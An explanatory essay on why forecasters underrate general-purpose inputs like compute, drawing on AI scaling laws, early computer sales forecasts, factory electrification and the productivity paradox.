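# Why Observers Underrate General-Purpose Inputs Such as Compute

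## General-purpose inputs and what it means to underrate them

A general-purpose input is a resource, such as electricity, data or computing power, that many different activities use to produce their results. The people who benefit from such inputs rarely see them. A patient looking at a scan or a shopper looking at a web page has little reason to think about the power station or the data center. Economists, historians and AI researchers have described many episodes in which informed people expected too little of a general-purpose input and focused on a visible product or a clever method instead. The best-known account in AI is a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who argued that methods which exploit more computation keep overtaking methods built on human insight. It is unclear whether these episodes reflect a real tendency or just make good stories, partly because "underrating"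 covers several different mistakes.

### Inputs, applications and derived demand

Alfred Marshall explained in *Principles of Economics* (1890) that people want bread for its own sake, but want a flour mill and an oven only because these help to make bread. Economists call the demand for the oven derived demand because it arises from the demand for bread. In this example, bread is the visible application, which people use and judge directly, and the oven is an input.

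Electricity is a general-purpose input because it can heat a bread oven, light the shop next door and run the trams outside, whereas the oven serves only one trade. Marshall also covered the case where several groups of producers need the same input. Each use has its own derived demand, and total demand is the sum of them. That total is simple to define but hard to forecast. Predicting oven sales requires a view about bread, while predicting electricity sales requires a view about everything people will make with it, including products nobody has invented yet.

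The benefits also spread beyond the customers who first justify the expense. Marshall observed that a railway built for wheat growing or silver mining greatly lowers the costs of nearly every other product of the district. Frischmann (2005) similarly argued that infrastructure in general creates value as an input to a wide range of productive processes. Many of the results are public goods or goods that no market sells, and they benefit people who never pay for them. The owner's earnings can therefore be a poor measure of the input's value.

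Economists have a related but narrower concept, the general-purpose technology. The term comes from Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (1992; journal version 1995), which gives such a technology three traits: it spreads to most sectors of the economy, it keeps improving, and it prompts further inventions in the fields that use it. In Jovanovic and Rousseau's restatement, the improvement should keep lowering costs. Not every general-purpose input comes from such a technology. Salt was the chief raw material of several industries in Marshall's day, including soda and bleach, but a ton of salt does not get better every year. Electric power and computers have all three traits. The third causes forecasters the most trouble, because the uses that will matter may not exist when they make the forecast.

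### Compute, and the methods that stretch it

Compute is the computing power used for a task. People measure it in arithmetic operations, or in the chips and time needed to perform them. One operation, such as a multiplication or an addition, is a FLOP.

Most arguments about compute in AI concern the training run, in which a model learns from data before anyone uses it. A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) estimate that training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the adjustment. A model with a billion parameters that trains on 20 billion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰, or 1.2 ×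 10²⁰ operations (FLOP). A machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would take about 33 hours.

Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets developers reach a given result with less compute. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better methods. If a company doubles its computing power and adopts a method that needs a third of the operations to reach the same score, its effective compute rises sixfold.

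In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) tried to measure the contribution of better methods. From more than 200 evaluations of language models published between 2012 and 2023, they estimated that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that rate held from 2014 to 2023, methods contributed a factor of about 22,000. Physical compute grew about a million-fold in the same years, so effective compute, the product of the two, grew about 22 billion-fold. These figures are imprecise. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks such trends, reports that published estimates of the yearly gain from methods range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold. The essay's own best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80% range from 2 to 50.

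### The scaling law

A scaling law is a fitted formula for how a model's error falls as compute, data or model size grows. For compute, the simplest form is

error = a × C^(−b)

where C is the compute spent on training, a is a constant that depends on the data and on how the text is cut into tokens, and b sets how fast the error falls. "Error" here means the model's loss, a penalty that is larger the less probability the model gave to the token that actually came next.

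Kaplan and colleagues fitted b at about 0.05. Multiplying the compute by ten therefore multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a fall of about 11%. Doubling the compute reduces the error by about 3%, and halving the error takes roughly a million times the compute. The formula applies when the developer enlarges the model and the dataset along with the compute. If the model's size stays fixed, extra compute stops reducing the error sooner.

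Researchers now usually add a floor to that fit and apply the power law only to the error above it. The error cannot fall to zero, because natural language is partly unpredictable even to a perfect reader, and Kaplan and colleagues already expected their curve to flatten. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, includes the floor and treats the law as a local empirical model, with different slopes in different settings. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured an exponent of 0.093 and cite others between 0.092 and 0.154. At those values, ten times the compute removes roughly 19% to 30% of the error above the floor, whereas the earlier 11% was a share of the whole error.

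Kaplan's team had also misjudged how to divide a compute budget between a bigger model and more data. They found that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73, but a 2022 study by Hoffmann and colleagues, known as Chinchilla after its model, found that model size and data should grow equally. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) traced most of the disagreement to the small size of Kaplan's models and to the parameters his team left out of its count. When Pearce and Song used Chinchilla's formula to simulate models that small and left out the same parameters, they got an exponent close to 0.73.

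Returns diminish when measured by error alone, and an 11% gain for ten times the spending looks like a bad bargain. But there are a few reasons to look beyond error.

The first is the growth of compute. Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, or roughly 10,000-fold in all. Under the early formula, that increase reduces the error by 37%.

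The significance of a drop in error also depends on the lowest error a model could reach, which Kaplan and colleagues guessed, very roughly, might be near 1.7 on their scale. If so, a drop from 2.0 to 1.9 cuts the total by only 5% but achieves a third of the improvement still possible. They also warned that a smooth decline in error may hide what look like changes in kind, much as an economy's steady growth doesn't show which technologies produced it.

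Gains in accuracy that look trivial on a test of single questions can multiply the length of the tasks a model can complete. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) considered a task made of many steps in which any mistake ruins the whole. If a model gets each step right with probability p, it finishes t steps with probability p^t, so the length of task it completes half the time is ln(0.5)/ln(p). That length is 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step, 138 at 99.5%, and about 693 at 99.9%.

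The formula assumes constant accuracy and no chance to correct a mistake, but the same researchers showed that real models don't fit these assumptions exactly. They gave models a list of words with numbers attached and had them keep a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step, but the larger ones stayed accurate for many more steps. Accuracy also fell as a model's own earlier mistakes accumulated in its context, though models that reason before answering avoided this. The multiplication is therefore real, but less exact than the formula implies. The argument also starts from accuracy per step, without showing how much that accuracy rises when next-token error falls. Finding out how much more useful work ten times the compute would produce therefore requires measuring the work itself.

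### Four different errors

People underrate an input when they expect less from it than it later delivers. They may underestimate how much of it there will be, how widely it will be used, or what each unit will achieve. They may also give it too little credit once the results are in. Writers on the subject often fail to distinguish these errors, which require different evidence.

Errors about quantity are the easiest to check, because observers can count the machines, the kilowatt-hours or the FLOP. They also grow quickly when the input compounds. If compute grows fivefold a year, it increases 625-fold in four years. Even a forecaster who expected threefold annual growth would have predicted an 81-fold increase, which is too low by a factor of nearly eight.

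Breadth of use is harder to forecast. A forecaster might get the total supply of electric power about right and still expect nearly all of it to go into lighting. This is Marshall's adding-up problem again, because the forecaster adds up only the uses already in view.

Errors about yield, meaning what a unit of an input achieves, often come from testing at the wrong scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer, the 2017 design behind most current language models, with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time. The Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest accuracy target and about one twenty-ninth to reach a stricter one. By their extrapolation, the advantage at 2017 compute budgets was about 77-fold. A researcher who ran only the small comparison would have missed most of what the new design could do with more compute. It is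 just as easy to overrate yield, and anyone who expected ten times the compute to cut the error to a tenth was overrating it badly.

Errors about quantity and yield can also cancel out. Someone who underestimates how much compute will be available and overestimates how much each unit will contribute may still predict AI capabilities correctly, so an accurate forecast does not prove that the forecaster understood the inputs.

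Credit is the hardest of the four to determine, partly because a product can depend entirely on each of several inputs. Bread can't be made without an oven or without flour, so one could credit either with the whole loaf. Marshall wrote of a related problem that when one plant serves several products, there is "seldom any rule of nature" for dividing the cost among them.

Ho and colleagues divided up the gains in language modeling using the Shapley value, a convention from game theory that averages what each factor adds over every order in which the factors could be added. By this measure, 60% to 95% of the gains came from scaling up and the rest from algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues then questioned how separate the algorithmic part is from compute. Of the 3,360-fold gain from better methods that they could reconstruct for 2012 to 2023, 88% on a logarithmic scale came from two changes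 whose benefit grows with compute: the move to the Transformer and a better division of budgets between model and data. In their example, the same series of models shows methods improving by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs and not at all when measured against ordinary Transformers. Their largest Transformer had only 29 million parameters, so the figures for 2023 rest on a very long extrapolation. Larger experiments would not remove the dependence on the baseline, though, because it follows from the arithmetic.

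Data further complicates the division of credit. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models on each combination of yearly model recipes and yearly datasets from 2019 to 2025. At their largest budget, better data was worth 12 times the compute and better recipes 3.7 times. They warn against concluding that the work on recipes hardly mattered, because they think it mainly helped by making much larger amounts of compute usable. A small experiment cannot measure that contribution, and no measurement can determine whether to credit it to the recipes or to the compute.

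### What counts as a case

Showing that someone underrated an input requires establishing who said what and when, which outcome the claim is being compared with, and whether the claim was too low or too high. These requirements rule out a lot of material. A remark that cannot be traced to a speaker is folklore and does not show that a particular person underrated anything. An undated forecast is also hard to judge because the period it covered is unclear, and a forecast for the next five years is not wrong because of what happened over the next fifty.

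A forecast should be judged against the outcome it addressed. Strong computer sales, for example, cannot refute a doubt about whether computers would raise productivity. Errors in assigning credit need a separate standard because they concern the past. They should be judged against an experiment or an explicit accounting, and the judgment can be no more certain than the method allows. A forecast that turns out too low can still have been reasonable given the evidence at the time.

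Any test of whether observers underrate an input has to count the cases where they overrated it too. If forecasts scatter evenly around the truth, half will be too low, and someone who collects only those will have many examples of experts underrating the input even though the forecasts are unbiased. A tendency to underrate shows up only if, in a set of forecasts chosen without regard to how they turned out, the low misses are more frequent or larger than the high ones.

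## How many computers the 1940s and 1950s expected to need

Lists of bad predictions often include three remarks about how few computers anyone would need. Howard Aiken, who designed Harvard's first large automatic calculator, supposedly said that about six would be enough for the United States, the Cambridge mathematician Douglas Hartree that three or four would be enough for Britain, and Thomas Watson, the head of IBM, that five would be enough for the world. These remarks are poor evidence that experts underrated computers, because they are second-hand at best. A less famous sales forecast from inside IBM is much better evidence.

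### Three famous remarks

Watson's remark has the weakest support. It is usually quoted as "I think there is a world market for about five computers" and dated to 1943. Kevin Maney, Watson's biographer, looked for it in speeches, company documents and articles of the time and found nothing. The German magazine *Der Spiegel* printed a version in 1965, but dated it to the early 1950s and applied it only to the American economy. Shapiro, the editor of *The Yale Book of Quotations*, wrote in *Our Daily Bleg*, an appeal for help, that he knew of no record of the "world market" wording before a 1981 book of mistaken predictions.

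IBM's explanation, which Shapiro quotes, is that people misunderstood a speech to stockholders in April 1953 by Watson's son, Thomas Watson Jr., who was then IBM's president. He said that the company had taken its plans for the IBM 701 to about 20 organizations, expecting five orders, and had received 18. If IBM is right, a story about surprisingly strong demand for one expensive scientific computer turned into a forecast of almost no demand for any. The computer engineer Gordon Bell has pointed out that even if the elder Watson did make that forecast in 1943, he would have been right for about ten years.

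The encyclopedia entry *An Unclear View of the Future* repeats, without a source, the popular story that Howard Aiken said in 1947 that six electronic digital computers would meet the computing needs of the entire country. Cohen (1998), in *Howard Aiken on the number of computers needed for the nation*, checked the documents and confirmed that Aiken once said one or two computers would be enough, but found that he was talking about one special kind of use. In 1952 Aiken also recalled that "originally one thought" half a dozen large machines in research laboratories would cover the country's requirements. His recollection is decent evidence that people had once believed this and that he no longer did.

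People often quote a second remark of Aiken's, from 1955 or 1956, though it concerns design and contains no estimate of demand. He said it would be an amazing coincidence if a machine for solving differential equations turned out to have the same basic logic as a machine for making out department-store bills. According to the philosopher Jack Copeland, Aiken was arguing that a machine designed for science suits business badly, because science involves complex processing of a little data and business involves simple processing of a lot. IBM's product line reflected the same view, with the 701 for scientists and the 702 for commercial customers. *Differential Equations and Department Stores* (Cook, 2021) uses Copeland's article to support a charitable reading of the remark, which otherwise sounds like ignorance of Alan Turing, who had shown in 1936 that a suitable program lets one general-purpose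 machine imitate any other.

Hartree's estimate comes from other people's memories. Lord Bowden, who joined the computer manufacturer Ferranti in 1950, asked him about the market for computers. *Three digital computers* (Landau, 2008) transcribes a 1969 lecture in which Bowden recalled Hartree's answer that the three machines then being built in Cambridge, Teddington and Manchester could do all the calculations Britain would ever need. Bowden added that Hartree told the story at his own expense for the rest of his life, which makes it more believable. The LEO Computers Society's *Douglas Hartree* gives a slightly different version, with perhaps one more machine for Scotland.

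The best-documented statement is rarely quoted. Sir Charles Darwin, a grandson of the naturalist, ran the National Physical Laboratory in Teddington, where Turing was designing a computer called the ACE. In 1946 Darwin wrote that it was "very possible" that one machine would be enough to solve all the problems the whole country wanted solved. Though hedged, his statement was written at the time and shows that at least some of the people in charge held this belief, even though the most famous quotations are bad evidence for it.

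### Counting the problems that already existed

The historian Paul Ceruzzi argued in "An Unforeseen Revolution" (1986), his chapter in the collection *Imagining Tomorrow*, that the pioneers saw the computer as a scientific instrument for calculations they already knew about. They estimated demand by counting those calculations, and so missed the uses that a programmable machine would create.

This method treats the amount of work as fixed, so a faster computer reduces the number of computers needed. That may help explain why people who understood the machines so well gave such low numbers. Suppose a country has 1,000 problems a year to solve and a machine can solve 100 of them. The country needs ten machines, or one if engineers make the machine ten times faster. The estimate is too low when faster machines lead people to attempt problems they would never have attempted before.

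Aiken's career fits Ceruzzi's account. He became interested in computing because the differential equations in his doctoral thesis took more arithmetic than he could do by hand. His 1937 proposal for the Harvard machine, according to IEEE Computer Society's *Howard Hathaway Aiken*, listed four ways in which scientific calculation differed from accounting. A scientific machine had to handle negative numbers as easily as positive ones, supply functions such as sines, run by itself through a long process, and feed each result into the next step. Harvard also agreed to make no commercial use of the machine. Harvard Magazine (1999) says he cared about "makin' numbers" and took no delight in making tools for others to use. He therefore had little reason to consider business uses when estimating how many computers would be needed.

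Watson was in the opposite position. IBM had about 90% of the punched-card business and knew very well how much office work there was. But in a memoir quoted in History of Computer Communications' *The Entrance of IBM*, his son wrote that Watson at first expected computers to have no impact on how IBM did business, and thought punched-card machines and giant computers "belonged in totally separate realms." IBM's engineers built Aiken's machine, but Ceruzzi says in *Bessie*, a chapter of his earlier book *Reckoners*, that they took it on as a military project and not as a prototype for a product. They didn't clearly see that a machine able to follow a program of any length was more than a fancier calculator. A good forecast would have had to consider Aiken's programmable machine and Watson's customers together.

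The stored program eventually connected them. Aiken's machine read its instructions from paper tape, and the programmers of ENIAC, the American electronic computer unveiled in 1946, rewired it for each new job. A stored-program computer keeps its instructions in the same memory as its data. The user can switch it from calculating a shell's trajectory to calculating a payroll by loading different instructions, and one program can write or change another. Ceruzzi says in *To the First Generation*, another chapter of *Reckoners*, that people only gradually understood after 1946 that a computer could process anything they could put into code, including words and records. Turing's 1936 paper contained the idea, but few people at the postwar computing conferences knew who he was.

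Even the excitement over computers in those years was mostly about science. Newspapers reported that ENIAC might help to break the sound barrier, predict the weather and unlock the secrets of genetics. These expectations were ambitious, but they left out routine business work such as payroll.

Thomas Haigh, who later wrote a history of computing with Ceruzzi, emphasizes the hardware more. ENIAC filled about 2,000 square feet, had a writable memory of 200 decimal digits, and could output results only through flashing lights and punched cards. In a column for Communications of the ACM, Haigh calls it a highly specialized machine in any meaningful sense, despite what Turing had proved about machines in theory. On this view, the pioneers described their computers correctly but wrongly assumed that later ones would be just as costly and awkward. This is a serious objection to Ceruzzi, because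 someone could have understood programming perfectly in 1946 and still not have expected computers in offices.

But some people did expect the wider uses. J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly, ENIAC's main designers, set up a company to sell computers before the Army had taken delivery of ENIAC, and they soon had a contract with the insurer Prudential. In Britain, the catering company J. Lyons was building a computer called LEO in 1949 and 1950 to automate payroll and other office work. Many people at the time regarded automatic computers as a scientific oddity, according to *Early British Computers*. Even Hartree helped, and Lyons valued his contribution enough to name LEO's headquarters Hartree House after his death. Foreseeing these uses in the 1940s seems to have been easier for people who had a payroll to run or computers to sell.

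### The IBM 650

In July 1953, IBM announced the 650, a magnetic-drum computer smaller than the 701. According to IBM's history, its executives expected to sell only about 50. IBM installed nearly 2,000, about 40 times as many.

IBM's accounts don't name the person who made the forecast or the period it covered, but it was too low over any period IBM could reasonably have meant. The first customer received its 650 in December 1954, and by the middle of 1955 IBM had installed more than 75, according to company records in History of Information's *The IBM 650 "Magnetic Drum Data Processing Machine"*. A year later there were 300, and the factory was finishing one a day.

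Price partly explains the 650's success. Computer History Museum's *IBM 650 System* gives the rent as less than $4,000 a month, while the 701 cost between $12,000 and $18,000. Renting also let customers start without paying for the whole machine. But the forecasters presumably had some idea of what IBM planned to charge, so the low price alone doesn't explain why they were so far off. They must also have misjudged how many organizations would want a computer at that price.

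They had some evidence to go on. When the 701 turned out to cost more to build than IBM had planned, the company doubled the rent, and to Watson Jr.'s "total amazement" the customers paid. But IBM's guesses about computers were not always too low. Two of Watson Jr.'s advisers had thought they could find customers for 30 of the 701s, and IBM shipped 19.

Business customers account for much of the rest. IBM first aimed the 650 at scientists and engineers, though it also said at the announcement that the machine would familiarize business with stored programs. IBM identified the right users but badly underestimated how many there were. The 650 worked with offices' existing punched-card equipment, so a company could adopt it without replacing everything. The first one went to the insurer John Hancock, where it was helping to calculate commissions for 7,000 agents within an hour. Other users switched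 the same machine between payroll, cost control, sales analysis and research. IBM also kept adding options, including magnetic tape, a printer and, from 1956, a disk memory, so someone's forecast of 50 sales was for a less capable product than the one that sold 2,000.

The computer scientist Donald Knuth recalled that IBM donated about 100 "free" computers to universities during the 1950s on condition that they taught computing courses. That is twice as many as IBM had originally expected to sell, but only about a twentieth of the final total, so the gifts can't directly explain much of the gap. They may have mattered more by producing graduates who knew how to program, but we can't tell how much from IBM's figures.

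The 650 helps decide between Ceruzzi's and Haigh's explanations. By 1953 IBM had a computer that was cheap and practical enough for ordinary companies, but its executives still expected to sell very few. Awkward hardware can't explain that. It looks much more like the error Ceruzzi describes, in which forecasters count only existing demand. One product is weak evidence for a general explanation, though. IBM also learned quickly, and by mid-1955 it expected to deliver more than 700 additional machines over the next few years.

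### Expectations after 1950

Schnaars and Carvalho (2004), in *Predicting the market evolution of computers*, read the published record from the mid-1940s to 1964 to learn what informed people generally expected, which quotations and single products can't show. They compared the hypothesis that nobody foresaw the computer's potential with the hypothesis that forecasters were far too optimistic, as they tend to be about new products. They concluded that experts did fail to foresee how computers would change people's lives, but only before 1950. After that, expectations soared, and forecasters escaped embarrassment because sales soared too.

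A summary in IT History Society's *The future of computers ain't what it used to be* divides the period into a pessimistic 1940s, a wildly optimistic 1950s and a realistic phase from 1958. Schnaars and Carvalho open their article with Watson's quotation about five computers and end by calling it a misleading guide to how experts saw the future.

This is better evidence than a list of famous mistakes because the search covered errors in both directions. Its main weakness is that it covers only what people published. Enthusiasts write articles about the coming computer age more readily than doubters do, and a company's internal sales forecast may never appear in print. That could explain why published predictions were wildly optimistic in the same decade that IBM expected to sell only 50 units of its 650 computer. Manufacturers also had more reason to be cautious than magazine writers did,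 because they had to pay for any computers they built and couldn't sell.

The two kinds of evidence together show that people did underestimate how broadly computers would be used, but only for a short time. The error was common in the 1940s, though never universal, and lasted a few years longer in at least one important company. I see no sign in this record that experts kept underrating computers for decades.

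By the mid-1950s the more common mistake was about what each machine would achieve. In a 1953 speech, business systems specialist W. B. Worthington warned his colleagues that the first company in each industry to computerize would "run rings around" the others. Haigh, in Communications of the ACM's *We Have Never Been Digital*, uses the speech to explain why hundreds of companies bought computers before anyone had shown that they were worth the money. The early results almost always disappointed, because the machines needed more staff, took longer to get running and were less flexible than planned. Companies kept buying anyway, and had installed thousands by 1958, according to *Chromium Plated Tabulator*.

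## Electric power, machine tools and computers in economic history

The first central power stations opened around 1881, but electric motors made no obvious difference to American factory productivity until the 1920s. The economic historian Paul David used this delay to explain why computers seemed to achieve so little in the 1980s. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), he argued that replacing a steam engine with an electric motor changed very little, and that the big gains came only after manufacturers rebuilt their factories to suit the motor.

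### From one engine to a motor on every machine

Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, traced the change to electric power through the engineering journals of the time. In a typical factory of 1880, one steam engine or water wheel turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling of each floor. Belts and pulleys carried the motion from these "line shafts" to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, however few machines were running, and used between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power. A single breakdown could stop the whole factory.

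At first, factory owners replaced the engine with electric motors and kept everything else. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, the new motors stood in the basement near the old engines, and one motor drove 1,200 looms through belts and shafts. The mill could now use power from a dam upriver, but nothing changed on the weaving floor.

In the 1890s some manufacturers began to divide their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. General Electric's plant in Schenectady had 43 motors, so it could shut down one department while the others kept working. This arrangement, called group drive, typically saved 20% to 25% of the coal. It also let owners put related operations next to each other, because the short shafts could point in any direction.

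The last step was unit drive, which put a motor on each machine and did away with the shafts. Most engineers of the 1890s advised against it for all but the largest machines because it required more total motor capacity. The machines in a group rarely all need full power at once, so a shared motor only has to cover their average load plus a margin. With unit drive, each motor has to cover its own machine's maximum. The motors in a unit-drive factory therefore often had five to seven times the total capacity of those in a group-drive factory with the same machines.

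The engineers left the benefits to the rest of the factory out of this calculation. Without shafts, owners could arrange machines in the order of the work, so materials moved forward through the plant instead of back and forth across it. Overhead cranes could travel where the shafts had been, and workers could take portable tools to a large workpiece. Roofs no longer had to carry heavy machinery, which made buildings cheaper and left room for skylights. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, add that unit drive made single-story factories practical.

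Power was too cheap for savings on it to matter much. Devine found that fuel or purchased electricity usually made up between 0.5% and 3% of the cost of a product. Even at the top of that range, a 25% saving on coal lowers the total cost by less than 1%. But in 1901 Francis Crocker, a professor of electrical engineering, reported that factories with electric drive often produced 20% or 30% more with the same floor space, machinery and workers. Crocker had co-founded a company that made motors, so he stood to gain from this claim, but his customers agreed with him. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had needed several times as much power as the old system.

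Anyone who judged electricity by the coal it saved underrated its benefits, because the comparison was accurate only if factories kept working in the same way.

### Why the gains took forty years

The table shows what share of the power that drove American factory machines was electric, alongside two measures of productivity. The electricity figures come from Devine's longer 1982 study, *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*, and he took the productivity measures from the economist John Kendrick.

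| Year | Electric share of power | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | under 1% | 127 | 78 |
| 1899 | 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Between 1899 and 1919 the electric share rose tenfold. Output per hour grew by 14% in the first decade and 12% in the second, slightly less than the 15% of the 1890s, and then by 72% in the 1920s. An analyst with only the figures up to 1919 could reasonably have concluded that electric power did nothing for productivity.

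David attributes the delay mainly to the fact that the old factories still worked. A manufacturer with a working steam plant had already paid for it, so switching was worthwhile only if a new electric factory would save enough to cover the cost of building it. Modern plants therefore appeared first in industries that were growing and had to build anyway. Elsewhere, owners often added motors to their existing factories, which increased their capital without increasing output much.

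Other businesses had to change too. Tool builders still designed most of their machines for belts and pulleys. In 1904 the engineer F. B. Duncan called for a complete redesign for electric motors alone, but a 1928 textbook still described building the motor into the tool as only a "trend". Power supply was another obstacle. In 1909 factories still generated 64% of the power for their motors. In 1919 they bought 57% of it from utilities, whose rates, according to David and Wright, had fallen substantially in real terms after 1914–17.

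Few people knew how to lay out an electric factory. The Detroit Edison Company responded in 1905 by lending manufacturers motors and doing the engineering work for free. Architects and engineers had to learn the rest one building at a time, so they learned faster when companies were building more.

These obstacles could have slowed adoption even if no one underrated electricity. An owner who kept an old steam plant might have known exactly what a new electric factory could do and still have been right to wait, so slow adoption is poor evidence of misjudgment. Manufacturers' statements are better evidence. Devine concluded that until the 1890s most manufacturers saw electricity simply as a good way to bring mechanical power to the factory. Some engineers understood more by 1895, about 25 years before the national figures changed.

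It is also unclear how much of the surge electricity caused. David and Wright use total factor productivity growth, the part of output growth not explained by additional labor and capital. In manufacturing, it was less than 1% a year for about three decades, then more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth accelerated in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests a general cause rather than a few lucky inventions. Electric power was one general change, but labor also became more expensive. War and then legislation ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 the hourly wage of industrial labor was 50% to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade before. Employers had new reasons to use labor carefully and to keep experienced workers.

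David's 1990 paper found that growth in electric motor capacity could account statistically for about half of the acceleration. But that estimate compares industries, and those that installed the most motors were probably also building new factories, hiring differently and adopting assembly lines. David himself argued that motors and new factories were worth much more together than apart, so it may make no sense to assign motors a separate share.

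### Computers and the productivity statistics

In July 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in the *New York Times Book Review*, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." The line was an aside in *We'd Better Watch Out*, his review of a book on American manufacturing by Stephen Cohen and John Zysman, though people often quote it as a verdict on computers. Cohen and Zysman believed that programmable automation had revolutionized manufacturing, but said they didn't need to show a break in productivity growth, because that would depend on how well companies used the technology. Solow called this a cop-out. He complained that the claimed revolution had coincided with slower productivity growth in every country, including Japan, but he made no forecast about what computers would do later.

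Productivity growth slowed before it recovered. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) reports that American output per hour grew by only 0.83% a year from 1988 to 1996, about 2.25 percentage points slower than from 1950 to 1972. Economists suggested that the statistics might be missing real gains, that enthusiasts might have oversold computers, or that the gains might depend on a long reorganization like the one electricity had required.

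There was also a simpler possibility, which Triplett (1999), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox*, lists among the common explanations: computers were still a small part of the economy. An input's direct contribution to growth is roughly its share of national income multiplied by its own growth rate. David quotes estimates by the economist Daniel Sichel for 1987 to 1993, when hardware earned about 0.9% of national income and grew by 17% a year, while software earned about 0.7% and grew by 15%. Together they added

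0.009 × 17% + 0.007 × 15% ≈ 0.26 percentage points

a year to growth. Even a spectacular boom in computers could therefore have been hard to notice in the national totals. David accepted the arithmetic but thought that it left the larger puzzle unsolved, because total factor productivity growth had nearly vanished, and small computer budgets do not explain that collapse.

The national average for productivity growth obscured a large change in manufacturing industries that used computers heavily. Issues in Science and Technology's *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth* compares these industries with manufacturing industries that did not. Before 1973, output per hour grew by 2.8% a year in the heavy users and 3.1% in the others. From 1990 to 1996, it grew by 5.7% a year in the heavy users and 2.6% in the others. Industries that were improving quickly for other reasons may also have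 bought more computers, so the comparison doesn't prove that computers caused the difference.

U.S. productivity growth finally picked up after 1995. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that output per hour in private business grew 1.5% a year in the early 1990s and a full percentage point faster from 1995 to 1998. The faster growth lasted until about 2004. In the lecture *The Productivity J-Curve*, Syverson (2022) counted slowdowns after 2004 in 27 of 32 OECD countries.

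The economist Robert Gordon thinks this short boom brought most of the productivity growth that computers could provide. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he puts growth in total factor productivity at about 1.9% a year from 1920 to 1970, 0.6% from 1970 to 1994, 1.0% from 1994 to 2004 and 0.4% in the following decade. He argues that electricity, the internal combustion engine and the other great inventions of the late nineteenth century changed nearly everything people did at home and at work, while computers mainly changed entertainment, communication and the handling of information. In his view, offices had mostly switched from paper to screens by 2004 and had little left to gain.

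Gordon's argument is much stronger than one that rests on Solow's remark, because the period he studies includes the productivity gains from computers as well as the delay before them. The pattern across industries gives his argument some support. *Lessons from a Career in Productivity Research* (Baily, 2023) finds that a few industries contribute a lot to overall growth, and that high-tech manufacturing was especially important in the United States. If much of the gain came from making computers more efficiently, and less from using them, computers look less like the electric motor of the 1920s, which raised productivity in almost every industry.

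In *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, Crafts (2001) used the same method to measure the contributions of steam in Britain and of electricity and information technology in the United States. He found that information technology's contribution was already relatively large before 1995, so computers may have looked disappointing mainly because people expected so much of them so soon. David calls a similar mistake "technological presbyopia," after the farsightedness that comes with age. Enthusiasts see the distant future clearly but not the obstacles just ahead. When the gains don't arrive on time, other people dismiss the technology altogether, so overrating an input in the short run can lead to underrating it later.

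### The productivity J-curve

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) presents a theory of how costly reorganization leads to errors in economic statistics. Before a new technology pays off, companies have to make complementary investments in the reorganization, training and equipment it needs. National accounts record a new computer as an investment, but they miss most of the time employees spend learning to work differently.

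Suppose a company has 100 workers who each make one unit a day, and it takes ten of them off production to design a new ordering system and train their colleagues. The accounts leave out the value of that work, so a statistician sees 100 workers making 90 units and measures a 10% fall in productivity. A year later everyone is back in production and the company makes 115 units a day. The statistician now sees a rise of 28% and attributes all of it to greater efficiency, because the new system doesn't appear among the company's assets. Measured productivity is too low at first and its later growth is exaggerated, so on a graph the error dips and then rises, a bit like the letter J.

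For the whole economy, the error in the growth rate is

measured growth − true growth = (s_K × g_K) − (s_I × g_I)

where g_K is the growth rate of the hidden capital that companies have already built up, s_K is the share of output which that capital earns, g_I is the growth rate of new hidden investment, and s_I is the size of that investment as a share of output. Early on, hidden investment grows quickly while the accumulated capital still earns little. If investment is 4% of output and grows by 25% a year, and the capital earns 2% of output and grows by 15%, then official figures understate growth by 0.7 percentage points. Later the investment levels off. If it is 5% of output and grows by 2%, while the capital earns 8% and grows by 6%, official figures overstate growth by about 0.4 points. (These numbers are only illustrations.) Once hidden investment and hidden capital grow at the same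 rate, the error in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' model disappears.

Hidden investment is hard to measure, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated it from stock market values. They reasoned that investors pay for a company's trained staff and good systems even though its balance sheet leaves them out. They compared companies' market value with their spending and found that each dollar of accumulated research and development was associated with roughly two to three dollars of market value. They treated the excess as a sign of hidden assets and of the cost of adjusting to new equipment.

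Using share prices to estimate hidden capital is questionable because the model assumes that companies are competitive and share prices are accurate. If investors value a technology company highly because it has few competitors, or because they are too optimistic, the method counts the excess value as useful hidden capital. The results therefore depend partly on how much market power technology companies have, which economists dispute.

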